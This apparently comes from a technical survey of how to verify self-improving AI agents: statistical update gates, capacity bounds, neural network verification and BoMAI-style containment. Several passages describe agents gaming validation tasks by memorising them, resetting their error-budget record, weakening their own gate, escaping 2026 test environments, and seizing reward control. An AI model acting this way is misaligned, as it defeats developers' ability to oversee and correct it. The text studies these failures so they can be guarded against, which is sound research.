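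An agent that fails on 1% of real jobs could recognise all 300,000 tests and pass every one. The tester would then conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 jobs, when the true rate is 1,000 times higher. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the tester more confident. Tests built from records of real jobs would be harder to recognise. Checking a random sample of the agent's actual work would avoid the problem more directly, but it would find failures only after they had happened.

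## Statistical gates that limit the risk across many updates

Showing that a self-improving agent almost never fails takes an impractical number of tests, but checking whether an update raises its average score takes far fewer. Several researchers have therefore designed gates that use statistics to decide whether a higher score reflects a real improvement. Some also limit the mistakes made over a whole run of updates.

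### Why a higher score can mislead

The simplest gate, called a greedy gate, compares the old and new versions of an agent on a small set of validation tasks and keeps the new one if it scores higher. But scores are noisy. Suppose a change to the coding agent makes no real difference, but by luck the two versions get different results on 10 of 40 validation tasks. The new version then has a 38% chance of scoring higher. If the agent proposes 30 such changes and the gate tests each on fresh tasks, it will accept about 11 of them.

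As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, repeated selection also favours versions that scored well by luck, and reusing the validation tasks adds another bias. An agent that can see which tasks it failed may write changes that fix only those tasks, and its higher score on the next test of the same tasks will be counted as progress.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often a greedy gate errs. Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their prompt. The gate used the same 40 problems in every round, and ZayxShawn checked each accepted edit on 120 others. In runs with no large improvement to find, the greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 edits, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on the other problems. The smallest model ended up 4.9 percentage points less accurate than it started, while the largest lost no accuracy.

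### PACE, which tests one update at a time

ZayxShawn's alternative, PACE, treats each test as a series of bets. It runs both versions on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets half of what it has on the new version at each remaining problem, so the money grows by half if the new version wins and shrinks by half if it loses. PACE accepts the update once the money reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss along the way, it takes ten wins.

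If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. The gate can therefore check the results after every problem and stop as soon as they are clear. Doing this with an ordinary significance test would make the test invalid.

In the runs with no large improvement to find, PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. In other runs, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would be a large improvement. PACE accepted only the edit that removed it, while 30% to 42% of the greedy gate's accepted edits were useless or harmful. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did equally well here, so the result supports proper testing in general more than PACE in particular. Each setting had only three to five runs, with small models that changed only their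 prompts.

PACE's 5% limit applies to each update separately. If an agent proposes 100 useless updates, PACE may accept five of them on average. The theorem also assumes that each update's results are a fair stream of evidence, which may not hold if the agent designed the update using the same problems used to test it. ZayxShawn offers experiments on this, but no proof.

### SGM, which divides a budget among its tests

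A gate can limit the risk over a whole run by dividing a total error budget among its tests. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (SGM; Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test that the new version has a higher average score. If test *k* has a chance of at most αₖ of accepting an update that is not an improvement, the chance of ever accepting such an update is at most the sum of the αₖ. SGM keeps this sum within a total budget of δ.

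One of their schedules sets αₖ = δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. The first *n* tests use a total of δ × *n*/(*n* + 1), which stays below δ however long the run. The table applies this schedule to a total budget of 5%, using PACE's rule of staking half the money each time.

| Test | Allowed risk | Budget used so far | Money needed | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | 120 | 12 |
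| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 202,000 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 4.995% | 20 million | 42 |

Every test uses up some of the budget, including those that end in rejection. The number of wins needed grows slowly, so a large improvement can still pass the thousandth test, but small improvements are much less likely to pass. Wu and colleagues considered an update that wins 55% of comparisons and is tested on at most 512. It passes a test at the 5% level 29% of the time, but passes the tenth test in this schedule only 4.6% of the time. Even the best possible test with the same limits would accept it only 14.6% of the time.

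In one experiment, SGM chose settings for a program that calculates integrals, over 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes each. A gate that relied on a quick comparison on eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs, while SGM never accepted one. SGM also reached a slightly higher success rate, 77.7% against 75.8%, but needed about nine times as many evaluations. A gate that ran the same kind of test as SGM at a constant 5% level also accepted no useless or harmful changes, and it needed fewer evaluations than SGM.

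The budget made more difference in a set of simulations, where it cut the share of runs with any error from nearly 4% to about 0.2%. But almost all the errors it prevented involved accepting changes that had no effect, and SGM also accepted fewer real improvements. A developer who cares only about harmful updates may gain little from the stricter limit.

Wu and colleagues also tried SGM on an image classifier. SGM accepted one new version, which raised accuracy on held-out images from 65.4% to 77.4%. It rejected the next, whose apparent gain of 0.4 points disappeared in the confirmation test. These two decisions show that the procedure can run, but not how often it errs. Wu and colleagues no longer count some of their earlier results as certified improvements, because the published bounds don't support certifying them.

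### TRUST, which limits the share of bad updates

A gate that must almost never err rejects many good updates. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, therefore limit the expected share of bad updates among those the gate accepts. Their gate, TRUST, counts an update as bad if it lowers the true average score by at least a set tolerance. Each round works as follows:

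1. The agent proposes an update, and a language model reads the history of the run and rates how promising the update is.
2. TRUST spends part of its remaining budget on the test. The default is an equal share for each round still to come, and the rating raises or lowers this within fixed limits.
3. It multiplies the amount spent by one more than the number of updates accepted so far. The result, up to a cap, is the risk α allowed for this test.
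4. It runs both versions on randomly drawn validation tasks and bets that the new one is not worse by the tolerance or more. Tasks that it may have used in earlier rounds make the bet harder to win.
5. It accepts the update if the money reaches 1/α before the tasks run out.

Gao and colleagues used a budget of 30% over 30 rounds, so each round gets 1% by default. Before any update has passed, the money must reach 100. After four have passed, the allowed risk is 5% and the money needs to reach only 20, unless the cap applies. The test becomes easier because one bad update among five is a smaller share than one out of one. A poor rating from the language model can waste budget, but it can't invalidate the guarantee.

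The guarantee depends on an assumption about reused data. Gao and colleagues drew on the same 200 validation tasks in all 30 rounds and set the tolerance at 10 points. With these settings, they have to assume that an update that truly lowers the score by 10 points or more will, on average, appear to lower it by at least 8 on reused tasks. An agent that memorises the answers to tasks it failed could easily violate this assumption. Gao and colleagues have no method for working out the right correction from data.

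The TRUST experiments used HotpotQA and DROP, which contain questions about written passages, and APPS, a set of programming problems. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen-3.8-Flash and could change their prompts, memory and workflow but not the model's weights. With the greedy gate, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates brought no improvement on 300 held-out tasks, compared with 2.78% with TRUST. The reported averages and errors imply that all of TRUST's mistakes came from two of its 30 runs.

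TRUST also raised the agents' scores by an average of 24.8 points, compared with 23.6 for the greedy gate and 22.4 for PACE, though its lead over the greedy gate could be due to chance. Its runs were much steadier, with the largest fall in score during each run averaging 0.05 points, against 5.0 for the greedy gate. TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the real improvements on offer, so those it accepted must have brought most of the available gain.

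Two versions of SGM did badly in this comparison, accepting only three updates in total across all their runs. They used different tests from the betting test that Wu and colleagues now describe, so SGM might do better today.

The measured 2.78% is also much better than the bound Gao and colleagues proved, which allows up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lose 10 points or more. Smaller losses don't count, so five updates that each lose 9 points would lower the score by 45 points while the share of bad updates stayed at zero. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this kind of gradual decline in 2021, in rules for approving updates to medical software, and called it "bio-creep". Gao and colleagues need the tolerance to prove that TRUST will accept nearly every improvement when it has enough data. But a developer who wants to protect a level of performance should also compare each new version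 with the original.

| | PACE | SGM | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | The chance of accepting a particular useless update | The chance of ever accepting a useless update | The expected share of accepted updates that lose at least the tolerance |
| Limit used in experiments | 5% | 5% | 30%, with a tolerance of 10 points |
| Later tests | Equally strict | Stricter | Easier after each acceptance, for the same spending |
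| Reused data | Covered by experiments only | Needs fresh random draws | Assumes a limit on the bias |

### A guarantee about an average score

All three gates protect an average score on a fixed distribution of tasks. For the coding agent, this could be the share of tests passed on bugs like those in the validation set. SGM can guarantee with 95% probability that every accepted update raises that average, but this guarantee doesn't limit rare disasters. An update that raises the success rate from 80% to 82% but deletes the user's files once in 1,000 jobs still counts as an improvement.

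The guarantee also doesn't cover alignment, because the score is only a proxy for what the developers want. If the tests can't detect insecure code, the agent may write more of it with every certified improvement. Developers could apply the same statistics to a safety score instead, but serious failures are usually rare, so certifying an improvement would again take an impractical number of tests.

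Open-ended learning also moves the agent away from the distribution that the gate sampled, so the certificate goes out of date, as a fixed test suite does. Wu and colleagues say that a change in distribution needs a new argument that the samples are valid, and that splitting the run into periods with separate budgets doesn't solve the problem. Even their method for reusing a fixed pool of tasks, which draws a new random sample for each test, guarantees only performance on that pool, which an agent could improve by memorising the tasks.

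Wu and colleagues also keep the evaluator, the confirmation data, the test's code and the record of how much of the error budget has been used beyond the agent's reach. If an agent could reset that record, it could give itself a new 5% budget whenever the old one ran low. SGM therefore can't certify changes to its own gate.

### When a learner can grow without limit

Wu and colleagues' gate tests whether each update is an improvement, but a long series of updates can also undermine the agent's ability to learn from data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when this happens, using the standard "probably approximately correct" definition of learnability. It requires that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough for the learner to come that close to the best available predictor with that confidence,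 whatever distribution the data come from.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all predictors it could reach has bounded capacity. Capacity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that the set can label in every possible way. Bounding the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because an endless series of versions, each with only one predictor and therefore zero capacity, could together include every possible predictor.

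In their example, the agent labels numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative, according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once. It can label any two points in every possible way, but it can't label three points as positive, negative, positive. In general, a polynomial of degree *d* can label any *d* + 1 points in every possible way.

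The agent may raise the degree by one whenever this improves its utility on the data it has. With 20 different data points, it can fit any labels perfectly once it reaches degree 19, even random ones, so a perfect fit is then no evidence that it has learned anything. More data would help for a while, but the agent can raise the degree again, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every polynomial it might reach. The guarantee holds again if the developers cap the degree. Switching to a different training algorithm while the degree stays fixed does not increase capacity.

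Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions:

- Validation: the new version's measured error must be lower by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.
- Capacity: all the predictors available to the new version must belong to a fixed family with capacity of at most *K*.

With high probability, every update that passes the gate lowers the true error by at least τ, however many updates there are and even if the gate reuses the same validation data. The gate needs no assumption like the one in TRUST, because ε is large enough to cover every predictor in the family at once. But the developers must fix the family and the thresholds before anyone looks at the validation data.

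The drawback is a large ε, which is roughly proportional to √[(*K* + log(1/δ))/*n*] for *n* validation examples and a failure probability δ. Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1, *K* is 100 and δ is 5%. With 10,000 examples, ε is about 0.10, so an update must cut the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. Lowering that threshold to 2 points takes about a million examples. The polynomials in this family could have a degree of at most 99, which makes them tiny compared with a modern neural network.

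The gate also limits the number of updates. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 1 point, at most 20 updates can pass. To improve beyond the family's best predictor, the developers have to raise the cap and collect more data, which gives a new guarantee rather than extending the old one.

An agent with unlimited capacity can still work well under the theorem. Large neural networks often do well on new data even though their capacity is too large for guarantees of this kind. Wang and colleagues accept this, and argue only that a developer who relies on it has no guarantee that holds for every distribution. Their result also assumes that the distribution doesn't change. An agent might gain by weakening the capacity limit, so the gate itself needs protection. They suggest keeping the gate fixed, enforcing it from outside the agent, or requiring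 each change to the gate to preserve the limit, but they don't claim to have solved this problem.

### Whether limited risk means limited improvement

SGM's tests become stricter for as long as the run continues. Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that this usually means the agent must eventually stop improving. This single-author preprint refers to a companion paper for most of its experiments. Its main calculation is easy to check, but interpreting the result takes more care.

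Scrivens considers a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update based on some measurement of it. The distributions of this measurement for safe and unsafe updates overlap. In round *n*, the gate accepts an unsafe update with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ, the true positive rate. Scrivens wants the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that total risk is bounded, and the sum of the TPRₙ to be infinite, so that useful change can continue forever.

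For a given amount of overlap, TPRₙ is at most *C* × δₙ^β, where *C* and β are constants and β is below 1. A stricter gate therefore also accepts fewer safe updates. If δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/*n*ᵖ for some *p* above 1, and the overlap meets a certain condition, both sums are finite, so the gate can accept only a finite number of safe updates on average.

Suppose a gate screens a million updates using a measurement that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and safe updates average 1 higher than unsafe ones. Scrivens calls this a separation of 1. Let the total risk budget also be 1. The best strategy is to divide the budget equally, so each update gets a risk of 1 in a million. The threshold must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, which is 3.75 above the safe average. A safe update passes with a probability of about 0.0000872, so the gate accepts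 about 87 updates over a million rounds.

Scrivens treats these 87 updates as useful, but the model only distinguishes safe updates from unsafe ones. The figure also depends on every proposal being safe. A risk budget of 1 is very high, because if every proposal were unsafe and the errors were independent, the gate would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one. With a budget of 0.01, the same formula gives only about two updates.

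The result also depends heavily on the separation. Increasing the separation from 1 to 3, which a developer could do by combining nine independent measurements that each have a separation of 1, raises the ceiling for a budget of 1 from 87 to about 40,000. Scrivens' ceiling assumes that the gate can't keep gathering better evidence, but a statistical gate does so when it runs more tests. Still, more tests help only if they measure the right thing. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three physical control systems, where a budget of 1 would allow fewer than two updates.

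The claim that bounded risk rules out unbounded change does not hold for every schedule. If the risk falls very slowly, with δₙ proportional to 1/(*n* ln² *n*), the total risk is finite, but the best gate may still accept an unlimited number of safe updates. The ceiling for a fixed number of rounds still applies. Wu and colleagues prove a related result that does cover slow schedules. If the strength of the evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, and the tests meet a further technical condition, the expected number of accepted updates is finite. For tests with up to 512 win-or-loss comparisons, however, their bound is 2⁵¹² times the error budget, so it has no practical effect.

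### Comparing the ceiling with a perfect verifier

Scrivens contrasts the 87 updates with about 500,000 for a gate that makes no mistakes. This gate starts from parameter settings known to be safe. Suppose a robot with these settings always stays at least 2 metres from any obstacle, and changing the parameters by a distance of 1 moves its path by at most 4 metres. Any change smaller than 0.5 then moves the path by less than 2 metres, so the robot can't hit anything. In general, if the safety margin is *m* and the effect of a change is at most *L* times its size, the gate can accept all settings within *m*/*L* of the original ones.

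This gate is sound, but the comparison isn't fair. The figure of 500,000 assumes that half of all safe updates fall within the permitted distance. If the proposed updates were larger, the gate might accept hardly any. The gate also uses the exact parameters and a proven value of *L*, which the statistical gate lacks. A statistical gate that could measure the distance from the safe setting could apply the same rule and accept no unsafe updates either. The region within that distance contains safe updates and no unsafe ones, so the overlap that the impossibility theorem assumes doesn't exist there. The comparison therefore shows the value of better information more than a difference between statistics and proof.

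The perfect gate also does not provide open-ended improvement. It can accept an unlimited number of updates, but they all lie close to the original setting. To go further, the developers have to find another safe setting and measure its margin. The robot's guarantee covers only the starting points, targets and obstacles on a fixed list.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, using updates that could change only a small added set of 147,456 parameters. An update counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 updates tested inside the permitted distance were safe by this definition, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. Scrivens estimated *L* from a sample of changes and multiplied it by five as a precaution, so the absence of mistakes depends on that estimate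 being high enough. The method has proven values of *L* only for systems with up to 17,408 adjustable parameters, and even there it can protect only a precisely defined property.

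## Proofs about trained neural networks

A developer could try to prove something about an updated network from its weights, rather than sampling its behaviour as statistical gates do. Once training stops, the weights are fixed and one pass through the network is a finite calculation, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs. The difficulties are the amount of computation needed and the choice of what to prove.

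*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form of the task. For a network Φ, a set of inputs *X* and a set of unacceptable outputs *S*, the verifier must show that Φ(*x*) lies outside *S* for every *x* in *X*. Often the property to be proved is local robustness, where *X* contains every image that differs from a given photograph by a tiny amount per pixel, and *S* contains every output that would change the photograph's label.

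### Bound propagation by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 2.2. Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through each step:

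1. *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, so *h*₁ does too.
2. *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. Adding the limits puts *y* between 0 and 3.

The true maximum is 2. The method overshoots because it treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as unrelated, although *h*₁ reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is 1 and *h*₂ reaches 1 only when *x*₂ is 0. The bound is correct but too loose to prove the property.

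Better methods keep each bound as a formula in the inputs. When *z* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. So *y* is at most (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 0.5, which never exceeds 2.5. Zonotopes, sets described by a centre and a list of directions, also capture how values depend on each other. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies them to global robustness, which covers inputs in general and not just those near one example.

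To finish the proof, we split it into two cases. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, then *y* = 2*x*₁, which is at most 2. Otherwise *h*₂ is 0 and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is also at most 2. In verification, this combination of splitting and bounding is called "branch and bound".

Interval bounds get looser with depth. Suppose we add hidden layers that each take the sum and difference of the previous layer's two values and apply ReLU, and the output is still the sum of the last layer's two values.

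| Hidden layers | Upper bound from intervals | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 144 | 32 |
| 19 | 17,711 | 1,024 |

The bound is 1.5 times too high with one hidden layer and about 17 times too high with 19.

### Why exact verification is hard

Every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. With 300 of them, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues, who built an early verifier called Reluplex, proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can always find a counterexample or rule one out in time polynomial in the network's size.

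A ReLU network can encode the logic puzzle 3-SAT, in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. Each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false. Then ReLU(C − A − B) is 0 when this example clause is true and 1 when it is false. Further units can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Proving that no valid input brings the total for all clauses to 0 means proving that the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast.

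This result is about the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers solved all 100 of the contest's puzzles of this kind, which had up to 100 variables.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on the same problems, using cloud computers of equal cost. Eleven teams took part in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Out of 3,373 problems in the main track, it proved the property in 1,982 and found counterexamples in 1,182.

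| Network | Parameters | Property | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | Ten rules about its turn advice | 139 proved and 47 refuted, of 186 |
| An image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Label unchanged by small pixel changes | 139 proved and 38 refuted, of 200 |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | Label unchanged by changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 proved, of 18 |
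| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label unchanged when each pixel value moves by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 proved, of 200 |

Many of the ACAS Xu proofs took about 2 seconds, although some of these problems originally took days or never finished. Fifteen of the 18 VGG16 proofs took 9 to 26 seconds each, and the other three took about 18 minutes each.

α,β-CROWN proved all of the properties for VGG16 but only 62% of those for the vision transformers, even though VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the organisers of the transformer benchmark had removed the properties that a basic method could prove. But difficulty also depends on the size of the input region and the kind of calculation. Attention layers in transformers multiply varying quantities together, and these products are harder to bound than ReLUs.

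Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, taking about a second each. This result should be treated with caution because the benchmark contains few if any false properties, so it would be unlikely to reveal a tool that wrongly accepts false ones. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere for wrong or unsupported answers.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. One network, trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove the label stable for 66.0%. For changes of 8/255, the figures for the same design fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

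The verifiers can also be wrong. Even α,β-CROWN incurred one penalty, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks compute with rounded numbers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, incurred no penalties, but its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months. A gate shouldn't have to rely on such a program being correct, and the organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to supply certificates.

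Proofs about language models are at a much earlier stage. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 models with tiny changes to the vectors that represent the input tokens. They estimate that these changes are about 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word. For a model with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases. The results for whole networks aren't full proofs because, like those of Scrivens's verifier on GPT-2, they depend on an error estimate from samples, which the researchers enlarge as a precaution.

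Frontier models are far larger than VGG16. Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many. But a smaller language model would still present other obstacles. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and a proof about a small region around one prompt would cover none of the others. An agent also feeds each output back into the model and acts on tool results, so a proof about its behaviour would have to cover the whole sequence of steps, and the bounds would loosen at each one.

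### Compact proofs

A general-purpose verifier does not use any knowledge of how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by using such knowledge, which they got from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a trained network. Their networks were one-layer transformers that pick the largest of *K* numbers.

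Suppose there are 64 possible numbers and inputs have *K* = 4 positions. Testing every input takes about 16.8 million runs, and each further position multiplies that by 64. If a researcher has worked out that the network attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, much of the proof could consist of comparing the attention given to each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers and checking that the network copies each number correctly.

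*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the result as a verifier program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the explanation is poor, the guarantee is weak but still true. The method is therefore also useful for judging explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* cites further work on it by Wu and others (2024) and Jaburi and others (2025). Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the network gives shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds.

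The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found was what they call "compounding structureless errors". Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which can shift the output by up to 0.01. A proof has to allow for all of them shifting it in the same direction, for a total of 1. If their directions are unrelated, the total will typically be 0.1 or less. In a large network, these allowances could easily exceed the quantity the proof is meant to bound. They also couldn't shorten one part of the proof much, and they studied only a toy task on networks without several standard components.

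Full proofs about parts of a larger network are possible. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 that track a repeated name. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tried to prove, for each of 60 prompts, that each head's main target stays the same under very small input changes. They could prove this on all 60 prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other.

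### Heuristic explanations and rare outputs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with guarantees about typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an alignment theory nonprofit, pursues this idea through what it calls formal heuristic explanations. Such an explanation treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to, and it can change when someone finds such a reason.

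Suppose a network misbehaves only when two internal signals occur together, one on 1 in 10,000 inputs and the other on 1 in 100,000. Treating the signals as independent gives an estimated misbehavior rate of 1 in a billion. If someone then discovers that the rarer signal never occurs without the other, the estimate rises to 1 in 100,000. A valid proof would not need this kind of correction, but such a proof might not exist.

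*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), from ARC, studies a test case for this approach. The task is to estimate how often a particular token is the model's most likely next token, given a distribution of inputs. Random sampling is little use when this happens very rarely, because a million samples will probably contain no example whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

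ARC compared two kinds of method on small transformers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects its estimate for that search. Activation extrapolation, which is more like a heuristic explanation, fits a distribution to the model's internal values and estimates its tail. Both beat random sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. If one input in ten reaches the first score level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through nine levels, the final event has a probability of 1 in a billion. Each step needs only a moderate number of samples. The method targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which are low enough to matter for a long run of updates.

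However, these methods give estimates, not upper bounds, and an estimate that is too low could let a dangerous update through. They also need a precisely defined input distribution and event. A single next token is easy to define as an event, but a harmful plan is harder because it may take thousands of tokens, none of them suspicious alone.

### What an update does to a certificate

A certificate covers only the set of weights for which it was proved. If an update changes the second hidden unit of the two-input network from ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) to ReLU(*wx*₁ − *x*₂), the same two cases show that *y* is at most 2 or 1 + *w*, whichever is larger. The limit of 2.2 therefore still holds when *w* is 1.1, but not when it is 1.3.

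This calculation also certifies a whole region of weights, since the property holds for every *w* from 0.8 to 1.2. Updates that stay within that region need no new proof, however many there are. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) does this with interval neural networks, which replace each weight with a range. Wider ranges allow larger updates but loosen the bounds, so the developer can widen them only while the proof still succeeds. Because small changes add up, the gate must compare each successor with the certified region as well as with its predecessor.

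When an update leaves the region, the developer may be able to repair the old proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the old proof's division into cases. In the example above, the old split still works for the new *w*, and only the arithmetic changes. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) rechecks the old argument for each case and searches further only where it fails. If only the last layer has changed, *Online Verification* reuses the bounds for all earlier layers.

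These repairs save the most work after small updates. According to *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, a large change may leave little of the old proof to reuse. An agent that redesigns its network or trains a new one from scratch will probably need a new proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports that systematic reuse of earlier reasoning is still limited in this field. Its own method keeps the network fixed and varies the question asked about it.

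Compact proofs may allow another kind of repair, because their verifier program takes the weights as an input and a developer can run it again after each update. If the successor still solves the task the same way, the bound should remain useful, but if it has learned a new method, someone has to work out a new explanation.

The Darwin Gödel Machine updates its scaffold but never its foundation model, so a certificate for that model's weights would remain valid after every update. But a new prompt could move the model's inputs outside the certified set, and a new tool could turn a harmless output into a harmful action.

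### Stable outputs and honest answers

Every property proved in the competition is a precise statement about numbers. The verifiers proved that some labels are stable, that some outputs stay within a range, that others rise when an input rises, and that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. Similar proofs could be useful for a small, fixed part of a self-improving system, such as a filter on its actions.

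One benchmark shows how far such proofs are from proving honesty. Its designers wanted chatbots to disclose that they are not human when users ask. The benchmark tests small classifiers of about 4,000 parameters, some that recognise this question and others that screen medical queries. For each example sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning, used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. The verifier must then prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

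In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 and refuting 662. A successful proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or a rewording that falls outside the box. It also doesn't establish whether the chatbot will answer truthfully once the classifier has recognised the question.

To prove that a model is honest, a developer would have to define *S* as the set of dishonest outputs. Whether an answer is dishonest depends on what the model takes to be true, and nobody knows how to identify that reliably from the weights and internal values of a large network. Specifying harm raises similar problems. A faster verifier wouldn't help, because there is not yet a formula for it to check.

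## Containment in theory and in the test environments of 2026

A rule about information channels is easier to state formally than honesty, for which nobody yet has a formula. For example, "No information leaves this room before the door opens" refers only to a room, a door and a period of time. Enforcing this rule also doesn't require a perfect harm checker, which no one can build. Designers can try to reduce the agent's incentive to escape or strengthen the barriers that contain it. In 2026, agents escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the reports give some idea of which assumptions fail in practice.

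### An agent in a sealed room

A reinforcement learner chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. If it counts reward over a long future, it may do best by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward and stopping people from interfering. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent designed so that it would gain nothing from such a plan.

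BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward.

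Suppose an episode has 20 steps and good work earns 0.8 per step, or 16 in total. If BoMAI persuaded the operator after step 5 to go out and take over the company that owns the computer, it would have collected at most 5, and the other 15 steps would earn nothing. Even a successful takeover would come too late to raise this episode's reward.

BoMAI also needs a safe way to explore. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions. BoMAI is more likely to call the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of calling the mentor falls to zero, and that BoMAI's reward becomes at least as good as the mentor's. The mentor may still be needed occasionally for ever, because their bound would allow a probability of 1/*i*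 in episode *i*. That means about 14 calls in the first million episodes, with further calls becoming rarer but never ending.

### How the agent chooses a model of the world

Affecting the outside world is useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI plans with a world-model that could wrongly predict otherwise. A world-model is a program that predicts observations and rewards from BoMAI's actions. BoMAI considers a huge set of these models, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and plans each episode with the most probable one.

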